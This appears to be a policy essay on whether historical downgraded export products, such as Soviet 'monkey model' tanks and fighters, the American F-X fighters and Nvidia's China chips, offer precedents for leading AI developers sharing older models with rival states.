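# Downgraded export weapons and chips as precedents for sharing older AI models with rivals

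## What is a downgraded export variant, and what would the AI version be?

A downgraded export variant is a version of a product that the supplier sells abroad and that is weaker than the version it keeps. Around 1980, for example, the Soviet Union was building the T-72A tank for its own army and the T-72M for foreign customers such as Iraq. The T-72A's turret had a non-metallic filler between its steel walls to blunt anti-tank warheads, while the T-72M's turret was plain cast steel. Soviet weapons simplified in this way for clients outside Moscow's closest allies were informally called "monkey models". American manufacturers have offered weaker fighters to foreign air forces, and the American company Nvidia has sold China weaker versions of the chips that train and run AI systems.

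The same arrangement could apply to AI models. A leading country or company could keep its newest model to itself and offer rivals the previous one, hoping that a rival with a model nearly as good would feel less need to race. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on how buyers of downgraded products have behaved in the past.

A downgraded export variant can be cut down or lagged. A cut-down variant is a current product with capabilities removed or limited, such as Nvidia's H20 chip, made for the Chinese market. A lagged variant is a complete product from an earlier generation, such as Nvidia's H200 once the company had newer chips on sale. Some products are both. The T-72M had a plain steel turret, but so did the original Soviet T-72, so the export tank was partly stripped and partly old. The distinction still matters because a buyer can learn different things from each type. A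 cut-down product may contain some of the supplier's latest engineering, while a lagged one shows how a complete earlier design works.

It also matters whether the buyer physically holds the product. Arms buyers nearly always do, so they keep their tanks after a quarrel with the supplier, even if the spare parts stop coming. An AI supplier can choose between handing over the model and selling a subscription, which it can end after a quarrel.

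### How a developer can share a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adds that such systems are general-purpose, so a program that only plays chess does not count, however well it plays. A model drops out of the category as better ones appear. Developers release models in succession, and people loosely call each major release a generation.

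A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of data. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. With access through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on the developer's computers, and the user sends requests over a network and gets answers back. The developer can log the requests, filter the answers, slow the service down or end it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, points out that anyone who downloads such a model can also remove its safeguards.

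*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) lists ways a supplier could limit the AI it shares with another state, and together they come close to specifying a downgraded export variant. The supplier could share a narrow model, such as one for healthcare, instead of a general one. It could train the model to refuse dangerous questions, restrict its speed or the number of copies running at once, and monitor how the recipient uses it. It could offer models "1-3 generations behind" its best. It could also grant API access, which it can revoke, instead of irrevocably handing over the weights.

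That last setting makes the most difference. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two options for allies in a US-led project. Users abroad could call the frontier model directly over an API, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed entity in an allied country, which would run the API itself. The model is the same either way, but somebody abroad holds the weights only if the project transfers it. O'Keefe worries that a recipient could then break the agreement and take the weights.

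Recipients, in turn, worry about cut-off risk, the chance that the supplier or its government stops supply or access. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes American export control directives as an effective "kill switch" for American models. He expects other countries to refuse to give up Chinese models while access to American ones could end overnight. Justen concedes in a footnote that a benefit the giver can revoke needs more credibility behind it. The leader's ability to revoke API access makes it safe for the leader to offer, but also makes it a poor reason for a rival to close its own laboratories.

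### What "one generation behind" could mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and they can come apart quickly.

The simplest AI version of a downgraded export variant is the previous release. Goldstein and Salib (2025) noted in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that r1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, the month before. DeepSeek was therefore one generation behind, or about four months counting from OpenAI's release of an o1 preview in September 2024.

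If the gap between models is measured by counting releases, the supplier controls the measurement. A developer could give a minor update a new number, or keep its best model for internal use and release nothing. Justen notes a milder version of this problem, in which American development becomes closed off and a model one to three generations old might still beat anything ordinary customers could get. An agreement would have to specify whether the gap is measured from the best model on sale or the best model in existence.

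A lag fixed in months is harder to manipulate, but the capability gap it produces depends on the speed of progress. If a leader promises models six months old and progress then doubles in speed, the same contract leaves the rival twice as far behind in capability. The contract could instead fix the gap in measured capability, say as a set number of points on an agreed test. The same doubling would then shorten the lag from six months to three, and the leader may regret signing. This approach also requires both sides to trust the test.

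On any of these readings, the offer has to be better than what the rival already has. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, put China's top models "several months or more" behind American ones. An American model that is several months old might therefore give a Chinese laboratory very little. Clare, Manning and Dennis similarly suggest in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that sharing schemes in general may be redundant if markets spread the technology anyway, as falling API prices and freely downloadable models already do.

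### Who has proposed sharing with competitors

Clare and colleagues identify three kinds of things a leading state could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. One motive they list for sharing is to make "losing" an AI race seem less bad, so that competitors take fewer risks. Offering a rival an older model would be a way of sharing access for that reason.

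An offer of older AI models would have to reduce the prize for coming first, and some theory suggests that this is the right target. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that each gain from arriving first but share the risk of a catastrophe. They get through the dangerous period in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a common rule on research. Removing the contest for leadership closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between those two cases if the probability at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap if it is 25 percent. These figures are illustrative and describe companies, not states, and sharing an older AI model would do far less than remove the contest.

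The closest published proposal to the "one generation behind" offer is an item in Justen's list, which concerns other states in general. For competitors, he instead suggests sharing narrow AI models useful mainly for defence, in return for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the weights of American models. He doubts that this offer would achieve very much. If the United States wanted China to stop its most advanced work altogether, Justen thinks it might have to go beyond sharing benefits and share power, such as frontier model weights, offensive military technology and a veto over key decisions. Otherwise, China might fear that the United States would break the deal and keep complete control of the technology, leaving China with little in return for its restraint. He also sees a perverse incentive, because a state that expects to be rewarded for slowing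 down has a reason to speed up first so that it has more to bargain with.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) formally models a bargain of this type in a race between a leader and a laggard. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. In one simple contract the paper suggests, the leader would hand over all its research up to a certain date, which amounts to a lagged variant of the research. The paper's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power.

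The argument for sharing knowledge instead of paying cash is that a laggard living on payments falls further behind each year, until it can no longer race. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

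This weakens the hope that receiving older models would lead a rival to wind down its own laboratories. The bargain in Stafford and Trager holds because the rival stays capable. If the rival used foreign models and let its own researchers leave, it would lose the threat that secures further models, so it would have reason to keep them if it understood this.

Other proposals involve either a more capable model or a narrower kind of help. The essay *Before parity*, written in April 2026, concerns Mythos, a frontier model that Anthropic had just released to selected partners and that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States would let a negotiated set of important Chinese firms have their code tested. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on how much text the model could process. Institutions in allied countries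 would face fewer restrictions. The Chinese firms would get a severely limited service that gave them a list of bugs in their own code. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is narrower still and looks for ways to make a competitor's AI safer without spreading the technology. Its precedent is American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, the devices that ensure control over nuclear weapons.

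Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go further than sharing older models and want both countries to have the best model at the same time. They reject a simple promise to share frontier models because either side could break it by secretly building a better model and passing its rival "an inferior version", in effect a downgraded export variant. They instead propose a joint laboratory, with a separately tuned model for each country and a roughly equal split of the computing power needed to run them. They argue that coming second in a race for decisive military technology could mean annihilation. An older model would do little to reassure a government that believes this.

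Several multilateral schemes would share AI systems or their benefits without singling out a rival. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them, which might reduce the strategic consequences of falling behind. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes putting advanced AI development into one international project. Member states would share in the benefits, even if they had no access to the project's internal research. O'Keefe proposes offering members subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them, dedicated computing capacity or cash if they adopt safety regulation and commit to non-proliferation. He builds the scheme around the United States and its democratic allies and leaves open whether other governments could join.

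The opposite policy also has strong backing. Anthropic wants the United States to restrict Chinese access to both chips and models and to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it has a commercial interest because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) support a dialogue with China but want access to American models kept off its agenda.

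### Two predictions and four tests

If a leader makes the offer anyway, one prediction is that the rival accepts and its indigenous programme, the effort to build its own equivalent, slows down. Frontier models are expensive, and a finance ministry would question paying to develop one when something nearly as good is available for a fee. Customers would switch to the foreign product, and domestic firms would lose the revenue that would have funded their next attempt.

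The other prediction is that the rival learns from the product and keeps building its own. Meanwhile, it uses the foreign model, perhaps to work on the code for its next model, and sees the supplier's power to cut off access as the best reason to develop a domestic replacement. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

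In-between outcomes are possible and probably common. A programme might carry on, but more slowly than it would have without the imports, and nobody gets to observe the programme that would have existed otherwise. What the record of a past sale can supply is an answer to four narrower questions:

1. Did the buyer buy? A rival that turns the product down is neither satisfied nor helped by it. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would allow American surveillance, so refusal is a live possibility.
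2. Did the buyer keep funding its own programme? Budgets and orders count for more here than speeches about self-reliance.
3. How long did the buyer's equivalent take? The comparison is with the product it bought. By the time the equivalent arrives, the supplier has usually moved on.
4. Did the product leak to third parties? Armies capture tanks and governments resell them. A thief can copy model weights for almost nothing, and even API access leaks: Chinese researchers already use American models through overseas proxies, according to MacCarthy.

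No single answer is strong evidence. If a buyer takes a long time to build its own equivalent, for example, that doesn't prove the supplier succeeded, because a buyer with too few engineers would take just as long without any imports.

The answers also depend on who is buying. A client relies on the supplier for arms or protection and has little prospect of building an equivalent. An ally shares the supplier's security commitments and may well have the industry to compete with it. A rival must plan for a possible war with the supplier. American policy proposals already distinguish between these groups. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended secure data centres with safeguards for the Gulf states, tailored government partnerships for Brazil and India, and the role of trusted frontier partner for Australia and the United Kingdom. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues,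 2025) focuses on Global Majority countries, a term for most of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Few of these countries are competing to develop frontier AI.

A country may buy a mediocre tank because no other is on offer, so its purchase is weak evidence of what a country with its own tank factories would accept. China, the rival in most of these proposals, already builds AI models not far behind the best. Its past purchases of Russian fighters and American chips are therefore better evidence of whether it would accept older AI models than Iraq's purchase of the T-72M.

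## What did Soviet "monkey models" do for Moscow and its clients?

The term "monkey model" became known in the West mainly through *Inside the Soviet Army* (Suvorov, 1982), written under the pen name Viktor Suvorov by Vladimir Rezun, a defector from Soviet military intelligence. According to the book, Soviet designers developed complicated weapons such as the T-72 in two versions, one full and one radically simplified so that factories could produce it quickly once the first weeks of a major war had used up the better ones. In peacetime, he wrote, the factories built both for practice, and Moscow sold the simple version to friendly states as the latest equipment available. Suvorov thought the sales also misled Western intelligence, which would examine an export vehicle and underrate the one in Soviet service.

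His most detailed example was the BMP-1, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. He counted 63 features missing from the export version, according to *Books Reviewed*, a review essay from the time in the Claremont Review of Books. These included the automatic loader for the 73 mm gun, the electric drive that turned the turret and a lead lining that protected the crew from radiation.

Suvorov isn't an ideal witness. General Sir John Hackett, who wrote the book's foreword, trusted him on what a junior officer could see for himself but sometimes wondered whether he was interpreting the evidence correctly. Kirkus Reviews found his description of Soviet equipment hard to take too seriously, and Reason's reviewer wondered in *Paper Tiger or Iron Bear?* whether he had stretched the facts for money or was a Soviet plant. At least one weapon he told the West about, the IT-130, never existed. It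 was supposedly a tank destroyer with a 130 mm gun on a T-62 tank chassis. As late as 1988 the reference publisher Jane's was describing another vehicle as an IT-130 without its gun, according to Russell Phillips' *Ghosts of the East*.

His claims about exports are better supported. The CIA's *The Falkland Islands and Lebanon Crises* (1982) says that developing countries had sometimes had to buy "downgraded or stripped export versions" of advanced weapons, especially from the Soviet Union. A US Navy captain wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1994 that both superpowers exported either older systems on their way out of service or scaled-down versions.

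The wartime production plan and the deception are harder to confirm. But Western judgements of Soviet equipment rested partly on export models, whether or not Moscow intended it. The Claremont reviewer complained that the journalist Andrew Cockburn had dismissed Soviet tanks largely on the evidence of weapons that Israel had captured.

### The T-72: stripped or just late?

The armour blog Below the Turret Ring, which draws on books by the tank historians Steven Zaloga and Rolf Hilmes, offers a less sinister explanation. It counts nine export versions of the T-72 against five Soviet production models and argues that export tanks differed from Soviet ones mainly in their date.

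The armour mostly supports him. Apart from its plain steel turret, the T-72M combined parts of the Soviet T-72A of 1979 with the older gun of the original T-72. The blog describes this as the only version that deserves to be called a monkey model. The T-72M1 then gave foreign buyers the T-72A's turret armour and suspension. Soviet factories began making it in 1982, three years after the T-72A. Czechoslovak and Polish factories began in 1986, when the Soviet army was already getting the T-72B. A buyer's armour was therefore about three years behind in the first Soviet-made tanks and at least seven years behind in those made in Eastern Europe.

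The allies got hardly better tanks than the clients. According to the blog, the T-72M1s that went to East Germany and Poland had the same armour, gun, engine and fire control as those that went to Iraq and India, and differed only in their protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Suvorov claimed that even Soviet divisions stationed in East Germany waited five to seven years for equipment that units in the Soviet frontier districts already had. If he was right, some of the Soviet army's own front-line troops waited longer for new equipment than a foreign buyer did for the T-72M1. Part of what looks like deliberate downgrading may just be the time new equipment took to reach forces outside the Soviet Union.

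It is less clear whether export tanks had worse fire control, the equipment for measuring range and aiming the gun. Monkey models are usually described as having a worse rangefinder, ballistic computer and night sight than the Soviet tank. The blog's comparison shows that allies and clients got the same fire control, but not how close it came to that of a Soviet tank of the same year.

Ammunition is the best evidence of deliberate downgrading. Against other tanks, the T-72's 125 mm gun fires a long metal dart at very high speed. Soviet designers made one such round, the 3BM17, specifically for export, and at 2,000 metres it penetrated sloped armour less well than the Soviet 3BM15. By 1991 both rounds were so outdated that they were good only for training, yet the 3BM17 was still the best of its kind that Third World clients could get. The blog's argument therefore holds for the tank but not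 for its ammunition. Supplying weaker rounds also gave Moscow an easy way to limit a client's whole tank fleet, and it could lift that limit by shipping better ones.

### The MiG-23MS: a new fighter with an old fighter's radar

The MiG-23 is closer to the popular idea of a monkey model. It was a fighter with wings that swept back in flight, and Soviet designers gave it the speed to let its pilot choose when to fight rather than the agility to win a turning fight. The Soviet air force received the MiG-23M in 1972. Its radar could guide missiles at targets the pilot couldn't see, and an infrared sensor could find aircraft by their heat.

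The first version of the MiG-23 that foreign buyers received was the MiG-23MS. Drawing on the accounts of Arab pilots and other sources, the aviation historian Tom Cooper explains in *Early MiG-23M/MS Floggers in Action* (2003) that Soviet engineers developed it in early 1973, after requests from Egypt and Iraq. They fitted the new aircraft with the weapons system of the MiG-21MF, an older and smaller fighter. Without the infrared sensor and long-range missiles, the pilot had to rely on short-range missiles such as the heat-seeking R-3S and get close behind an enemy who might be able to shoot from much further away. The aircraft that Iraq received also had no radar warning receiver, the device that tells a pilot when an enemy radar is tracking him, so Iraqi pilots often noticed radar-guided missiles too late.

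The MiG-23MS was a cut-down variant, and the parts substituted for the missing ones were older technology. The later MiG-23MF restored most of what was missing, with the same type of radar as the MiG-23M, the infrared sensor and the medium-range R-23 missile. Syria was flying some by June 1982, ten years after the Soviet air force got the MiG-23M. That wait was much longer than the three years between the T-72A and the first T-72M1, and it was for the equipment that mattered most in combat.

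### How much of the losing was the equipment?

Israel invaded southern Lebanon on 6 June 1982, and over the following days its air force won one of the most lopsided air battles in history. The CIA report of that August put Syria's losses at more than 80 MiGs and Israel's at virtually none. Syrian sources say Syria lost 85 aircraft and Israel lost 21 aircraft and helicopters. Israel denies losing any in air combat.

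The MiG-23MS, a monkey model, barely took part in the June 1982 fighting, so it explains little of Syria's losses. Syria held it back for the first three days, and Cooper counts only four lost between April 1981 and the end of the fighting. Syria lost far more of its older MiG-21s. On 9 June, the first day of the large air battles, Syrian pilots in the MiG-23MS claimed one Israeli aircraft and lost two of their own, while pilots in the better-equipped MiG-23MF claimed three and lost three. These figures suggest that the better radar helped, but the numbers are tiny and Israel disputes the kills.

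Israel's tactics that day would have troubled almost any fighter. First, 26 Israeli Phantoms attacked Syria's radars in Lebanon with missiles that home in on radar signals, and Israel claimed to have destroyed or neutralised 19 of the radars. Syria then sent up 54 MiG-21s and MiG-23s to meet a second wave of attackers. Ground controllers had to guide them with long-range radars inside Syria. Mountain ridges partly blocked the radars' view, and Israel jammed both the radars and the pilots' radios. Meanwhile, Israeli radar planes directed fighters waiting at low level between the hills. A Syrian colonel who flew 13 MiG-23 missions told Cooper that his radar went black within 10 to 15 kilometres of the enemy. He remembered inexperienced pilots dying because they always obeyed the ground controllers, and he credited his survival to an older colleague's advice not to.

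The CIA's analysts similarly listed planning, tactics, training and electronic warfare among the reasons for Israel's victory, along with its American aircraft and missiles. They noted that Israel devoted far more time to training than almost any other country. This doesn't rule out equipment as a cause, since electronic warfare depends partly on equipment and Syria's was worse. But even with the MiG-23Ms that Soviet regiments flew, Syrian pilots would still have flown into an ambush they couldn't see.

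Iraq comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it changed its tactics while keeping the same aircraft. When it went to war with Iran in September 1980, its MiG-23s did badly against the F-14s that Iran had bought from the United States under the Shah. On 25 September, two F-14s caught six MiG-23MSs half a minute after take-off and quickly shot down two. In October, F-14s shot down 11 MiG-23BNs, the ground-attack version. French instructors arrived that winter and the following spring, and Iraq stopped sending large formations deep into Iran. Instead, pairs of MiG-23BNs bombed targets near the front, waited for Iranian fighters to chase them, then accelerated away and led them past anti-aircraft batteries or waiting MiGs. In April and May 1981, this worked well enough that Iran had to move a full squadron of F-14s to a base within range of Iraqi artillery.

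The new tactics let Iraq use the MiG-23's acceleration, the one thing Moscow hadn't taken out of the aircraft, but they couldn't make up for what it lacked in radar. Iraqi pilots had orders to avoid the F-14 "at all costs", and after a first clash with the relocated squadron, Iraq's MiG-23s stopped flying so far into Iran.

In 1991 Iraq fought the United States with export T-72s and some tanks it had assembled or modified itself. Its T-72s apparently failed to destroy a single American M1 Abrams tank, even with direct hits. Here the ammunition probably did matter. Robert Scales, in the US Army's account of the war, argued that the 125 mm gun could have penetrated the front of an Abrams at 1,000 metres with modern rounds, which Iraq didn't have. But Iraqi crews would still have had to hit an Abrams at that range. Even the Soviet army's own T-72A would have been a 12-year-old design facing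 newer tanks with better-trained crews.

Maintenance also matters. The captain in *Proceedings* pointed out that for developing countries' forces in general, equipment from several suppliers, too few skilled mechanics and dependence on foreign repairs meant that a weapon might meet its specifications only on the day it was delivered. Iraq's performance is therefore poor evidence of how much Moscow had held back.

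### Were the clients satisfied?

Clients kept buying Soviet weapons mostly because of price and politics rather than quality. The CIA's *Soviet Arms* (1985) surveyed 16 non-communist developing countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, that had come to depend on the Soviet bloc for arms since 1974. Moscow delivered quickly, charged little and asked few questions about how buyers treated their own people. Five of the 16 had turned to the bloc only after Western governments refused them. Six wanted arms mainly because of a hostile neighbour, and another six mainly because they feared a rebellion.

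Those motives help explain why a downgraded weapon could be acceptable. A government worried about rebels gains a great deal from any tank, and one worried about a neighbour needs something better than the neighbour has, which Moscow sometimes offered. Neither government expected to fight the Soviet army, so neither compared its purchase with what that army used. A rival in AI, however, would compare an older model with the supplier's newest one.

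Iraq shows that a client's standard for a weapon depends on the opponent. Iraq had expected the MiG-23 to match the F-14s that Iran had ordered, and Cooper describes its air force as "terribly disappointed". It moved the MiG-23MS from the interceptor role to the units supporting the army. Even so, it liked the ground-attack version's bomb load and ordered 60 more of those aircraft. During its campaign against the Kurds in 1974 and 1975, it refused to send the ground-attack MiG-23s into action until Moscow promised another 15.

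The defeat in Lebanon made the dissatisfaction harder for Moscow to ignore. In August 1982 CIA analysts expected clients to press for later generations of equipment and better training, but thought that most couldn't switch to Western suppliers, for political or financial reasons. The analysts suggested that Jordan might cut its follow-on orders for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, but in December 1984 Jordan bought more Soviet missiles, largely because Washington had refused to sell it the Stinger.

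Moscow responded almost immediately by offering better weapons. According to the CIA's *Soviet and East European Military Transfers to Non-Communist LDCs* (1983), it promised or sold more kinds of modern weapon to developing countries over about two years than in any period since the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, even at the risk of exposing its military technology. New agreements with Iraq and Syria included newer tanks, more sophisticated fighters and air defence missiles, on easier repayment terms. Total Soviet arms agreements with non-communist developing countries rose 40 percent in 1982 to $9.1 billion, nearly 90 percent of it from Iraq, Syria and India. Iraq and Syria were replacing heavy losses, so their orders don't show that they were satisfied with Soviet weapons, but the better equipment they were offered suggests that the old export standard was no longer enough.

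Competition was a large part of the reason some buyers could get a smaller downgrade. Since the start of its war with Iran, Iraq had bought more than $12 billion of Western equipment, about four times what it bought from the Soviet Union, and much of it was more advanced than anything Moscow had supplied. The CIA's analysts thought Moscow had almost certainly improved its terms for Iraq and India largely in response to their efforts to depend less on it.

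### Egypt's break with Moscow

Egypt was the first country to ask for the MiG-23, in 1970. The aircraft wasn't yet in production, and Moscow refused. Early in 1974 Egypt bought 20: eight MiG-23MS fighters, eight ground-attack MiG-23BNs and four trainers. By late 1975 it had put them all in storage.

The CIA attributes Egypt's break with Moscow to a cut in arms shipments rather than to poor aircraft. Moscow kept delivering large quantities of arms after President Sadat expelled Soviet military advisers in 1972, which allowed Egypt to prepare for the 1973 war. In 1975 Moscow cut shipments to make Sadat reconsider his policies. He responded in 1976 and 1977 by closing Soviet military facilities, ending the friendship treaty and turning to the West for arms. Somalia reacted in much the same way after Moscow stopped supplying it with arms.

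Of the 35 non-communist developing countries that had depended on Soviet-bloc arms since 1954, seven no longer had a major arms relationship with the bloc by 1985. The CIA analysts attributed four of these breaks to coups or attempted coups and their aftermath, two largely to Moscow's interruption of deliveries, and one to a new president who preferred China and the United States. They didn't blame poor equipment for any of the seven, so interrupted deliveries drove away more clients than downgraded weapons did.

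Military sales earned Moscow an estimated $7–8 billion a year in hard currency between 1980 and 1982, about 15 percent of its total hard-currency earnings. Seven of the 16 countries in the CIA's survey let it use their airfields and ports, and the recipients supported it more in international organisations. However, the CIA analysts knew of no non-aligned government that had changed its ideology because it bought Soviet arms.

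The trade also gave Russia a bad reputation as an exporter. In 2008 Algeria returned 15 MiG-29s and refused to take another 19, complaining of substandard components. StrategyPage's *The Curse of the Monkey Model* (2008) connected the dispute to a reputation that dated from the 1970s. Russia denied the complaint, but buyers may doubt such denials from a seller that once passed off weaker versions as the latest equipment.

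### Where Egypt's MiG-23s went

Egypt still had its Soviet aircraft after the break, and other countries wanted to examine them. Cooper reports that in 1978 China acquired two MiG-23MSs, two MiG-23BNs, two MiG-23 trainers, ten MiG-21MFs and ten air-to-surface missiles in exchange for spare parts and technical support for Egypt's older MiGs. China already built its own copies of Soviet fighters, so it could supply the parts and make use of the samples.

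Egypt soon made a similar deal with the United States. It sent its remaining six MiG-23MSs and six MiG-23BNs, along with 16 MiG-21MFs and several other aircraft, to the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which evaluated enemy equipment. In return, Egypt received American weapons and support, including Sidewinder missiles that it fitted to its remaining MiG-21s. In 1979 one of those MiG-21s shot down a Libyan MiG-23MS.

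The numbers come only from Cooper's account, so they call for some caution. But they are consistent with his figures for Egypt's purchases, since two and six add up to the eight of each combat version.

The leak came about four years after the purchase, and it hurt other clients. Iranian pilots had tried out MiG-21s and MiG-23s in the United States before the 1979 revolution, and Cooper gives this as one reason Iraq later lost so many aircraft to Iran. The MiG-23s presumably came from Egypt, so Moscow's quarrel with Egypt may have contributed to Iraq's losses.

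Downgrading couldn't stop a client from changing sides, but it limited the technology the client could pass to Moscow's rivals. Because Egypt had the MiG-23MS and not the MiG-23M, China and the United States got the new airframe and engine but an old fighter's weapons system. They didn't get the better radar, at least not from Egypt.

### Could the clients have built their own?

Most of Moscow's clients could not have built their own fighters. Syria had no prospect of building a MiG-23, and neither did the sub-Saharan countries in the CIA's survey, so their lack of fighter programmes is no evidence that buying Soviet aircraft discouraged them from starting one. The record is much better evidence of what dependent buyers will tolerate, and none of Moscow's customers was a rival.

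India is the most useful exception. It bought Soviet arms without depending on Moscow, and it already built Soviet fighters and missiles under licence. About a third of the $3 billion in arms agreements it signed with Moscow in 1982 covered licences to produce the MiG-27, a strike aircraft developed from the MiG-23. According to the CIA, Moscow had never before released production technology of that kind outside the Warsaw Pact, its alliance with Eastern Europe. India also had another supplier, and signed an agreement that year to buy the French Mirage 2000. It used Soviet sales to develop its aircraft production, though it was still building Soviet designs.

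## Did weaker American fighters stop buyers from building their own?

Some of Washington's customers could build a fighter, unlike most of Moscow's. Taiwan and South Korea both assembled American F-5s under licence and later developed their own fighters, so their histories show what happened to a domestic programme when Washington sold aircraft or refused to. All the buyers in these cases were US allies or partners. They had some hope of getting the best American aircraft if they asked, and none was preparing to fight the US Air Force.

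### Carter's ban and its exception

From the early 1960s, the usual American fighter for poorer friendly countries was the Northrop F-5, a light jet that was cheap to buy and easy to maintain. More than 2,300 went abroad, about 900 of them as military aid. The US services flew it only for tests and training, so it was a second-tier aircraft in practice. *Northrop's F-20 Tigershark* (Bessette, 1986), a history of the F-5's successor by a member of the US Intelligence Community Staff, reports that the government had never called the F-5 second-tier in any document.

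President Carter came close to ending this kind of trade. His directive of May 1977, reproduced in the State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–13*, called arms transfers "an exceptional foreign policy implement" and ordered a cut in their total value. It barred the United States from being the first supplier to bring a significantly more capable weapon into a region. Only NATO countries, Japan, Australia and New Zealand could receive advanced weapons developed or heavily modified solely for export. Carter's public statement, in Jewish Virtual Library's *Jimmy Carter Administration*, was stricter and ruled out developing such weapons at all. Carter wanted to sell fewer weapons, and a cheap export fighter would have worked against that.

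The policy left a gap between the F-5E, which was the latest F-5, and the F-16, the new fighter General Dynamics was building for the US Air Force. A country that needed a better fighter than the F-5E could ask for the F-16 or go to another supplier, and France was selling advanced fighters with few restrictions. Northrop, which depended heavily on exports, lobbied hard for a change. Carter approved an exception in late 1979, and his administration announced it on 4 January 1980.

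The exception allowed companies to develop an "intermediate" export fighter, the F-X, with a cost and performance between those of the F-5E and the F-16. It would be used mainly for air defence. Its range and bomb load had to be small enough that it clearly wasn't an advanced fighter, and buyers were not supposed to be able to upgrade it much without American approval. The manufacturers would pay for development themselves, with no guaranteed orders. Officials hoped that offering this deliberately limited aircraft would forestall requests for the F-16.

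Eight days later Carter's national security adviser told the secretaries of state and defence that the president had approved F-16s for Egypt in principle (Brzezinski, 1980, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*). The secretaries were to tell Egypt that it could also have the F-X, "if developed".

### The F-16/79 and the F-20

General Dynamics risked very little on its F-X candidate, the F-16/79, which was an F-16 fitted with an older engine, the J79. The engine reduced the aircraft's range and its manoeuvrability at low altitude but improved some of its performance higher up. This was meant to make it worse at attacking ground targets but still useful for defence. It first flew in October 1980. Bessette puts the company's investment at about $50 million. *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X*, a 1984 paper by Blose, a US Air Force colonel,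 puts the development cost at about $20 million.

Northrop started from the F-5E and replaced its two small engines with a single modern one that produced at least 50 percent more thrust than the pair. This raised the top speed from Mach 1.5 to more than Mach 2. Northrop originally called the aircraft the F-5G, partly because it hoped to sell the plane to Taiwan and wanted it to look like a modest update that would cause less trouble with Beijing.

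When no orders came, Northrop gave the aircraft a new radar, navigation system and cockpit, and in November 1982 the Pentagon agreed to rename it the F-20. By 1986, Bessette judged it equal in many respects to the latest F-16s, at a much lower price. It was no longer much of a downgraded export variant, but customers still saw it as one.

Northrop had spent over $600 million of its own money on the F-20 by late 1983. It gave up at the end of 1986 without having sold one. By then, the fighter had cost the company and its subcontractors more than $1.2 billion, according to *A Case Study of the F-20 Tigershark* (Martin and Schmidt, 1987).

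### Why the buyers held out

The Reagan administration kept the F-X policy but repeatedly approved F-16 sales as exceptions. In 1981 it agreed to sell F-16s to South Korea, Pakistan and Venezuela, all potential F-X customers. Pakistan turned down the F-5G because Northrop hadn't built it yet, and received its first six F-16s within a year.

The Venezuelan sale probably did the most damage. Officials justified it by pointing to Soviet-built MiG-23s in Cuba, an argument Bessette found unconvincing. If Venezuela could have the F-16, it was hard to tell its neighbours that they didn't need it. In August 1982 an American team flew to Peru to offer 26 F-16/79s. Blose reports that the head of Peru's air force cancelled his appointment with the team when he learned that the plane wasn't the full F-16.

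Jordan was more calculating. It said it might be interested in the F-20 later, but pressed for the F-16 first because it feared that accepting the F-20 would hurt its chances of getting the better aircraft. By that reasoning, a useful and affordable second-best product may still not be worth accepting, because buying it would show the supplier that the buyer will settle for less.

Washington tried to remove this worry in the Persian Gulf by offering Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar the F-X with an assurance that it would sell them an advanced fighter once they had absorbed the F-X. None of them bought it on those terms either.

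Singapore ordered a small batch of F-16/79s, but after Washington cleared Thailand to buy the F-16, Singapore insisted on the same treatment and got it. Washington had refused advanced fighters to six countries and offered them the F-X instead, but it later cleared four of them for the F-16. Richard Armitage, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress in March 1984 that "we cannot force these countries to buy the F-X".

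By then buyers had taken more than 1,100 fighters of other types since the F-X policy began. William Schneider, the State Department official responsible for arms transfers, told the same hearing that many countries rejected the F-X aircraft mainly because the US Air Force didn't fly them. Some also saw them as less than first class because of the design limits Washington had published. A former Air Force secretary had predicted this reaction to the F-16/79, saying countries didn't like to buy aircraft whose performance had been degraded. The trade magazine Australian Aviation's *Update* said any buyer would have to ask why it had settled for a "detuned" F-16 when so many other countries had the real one.

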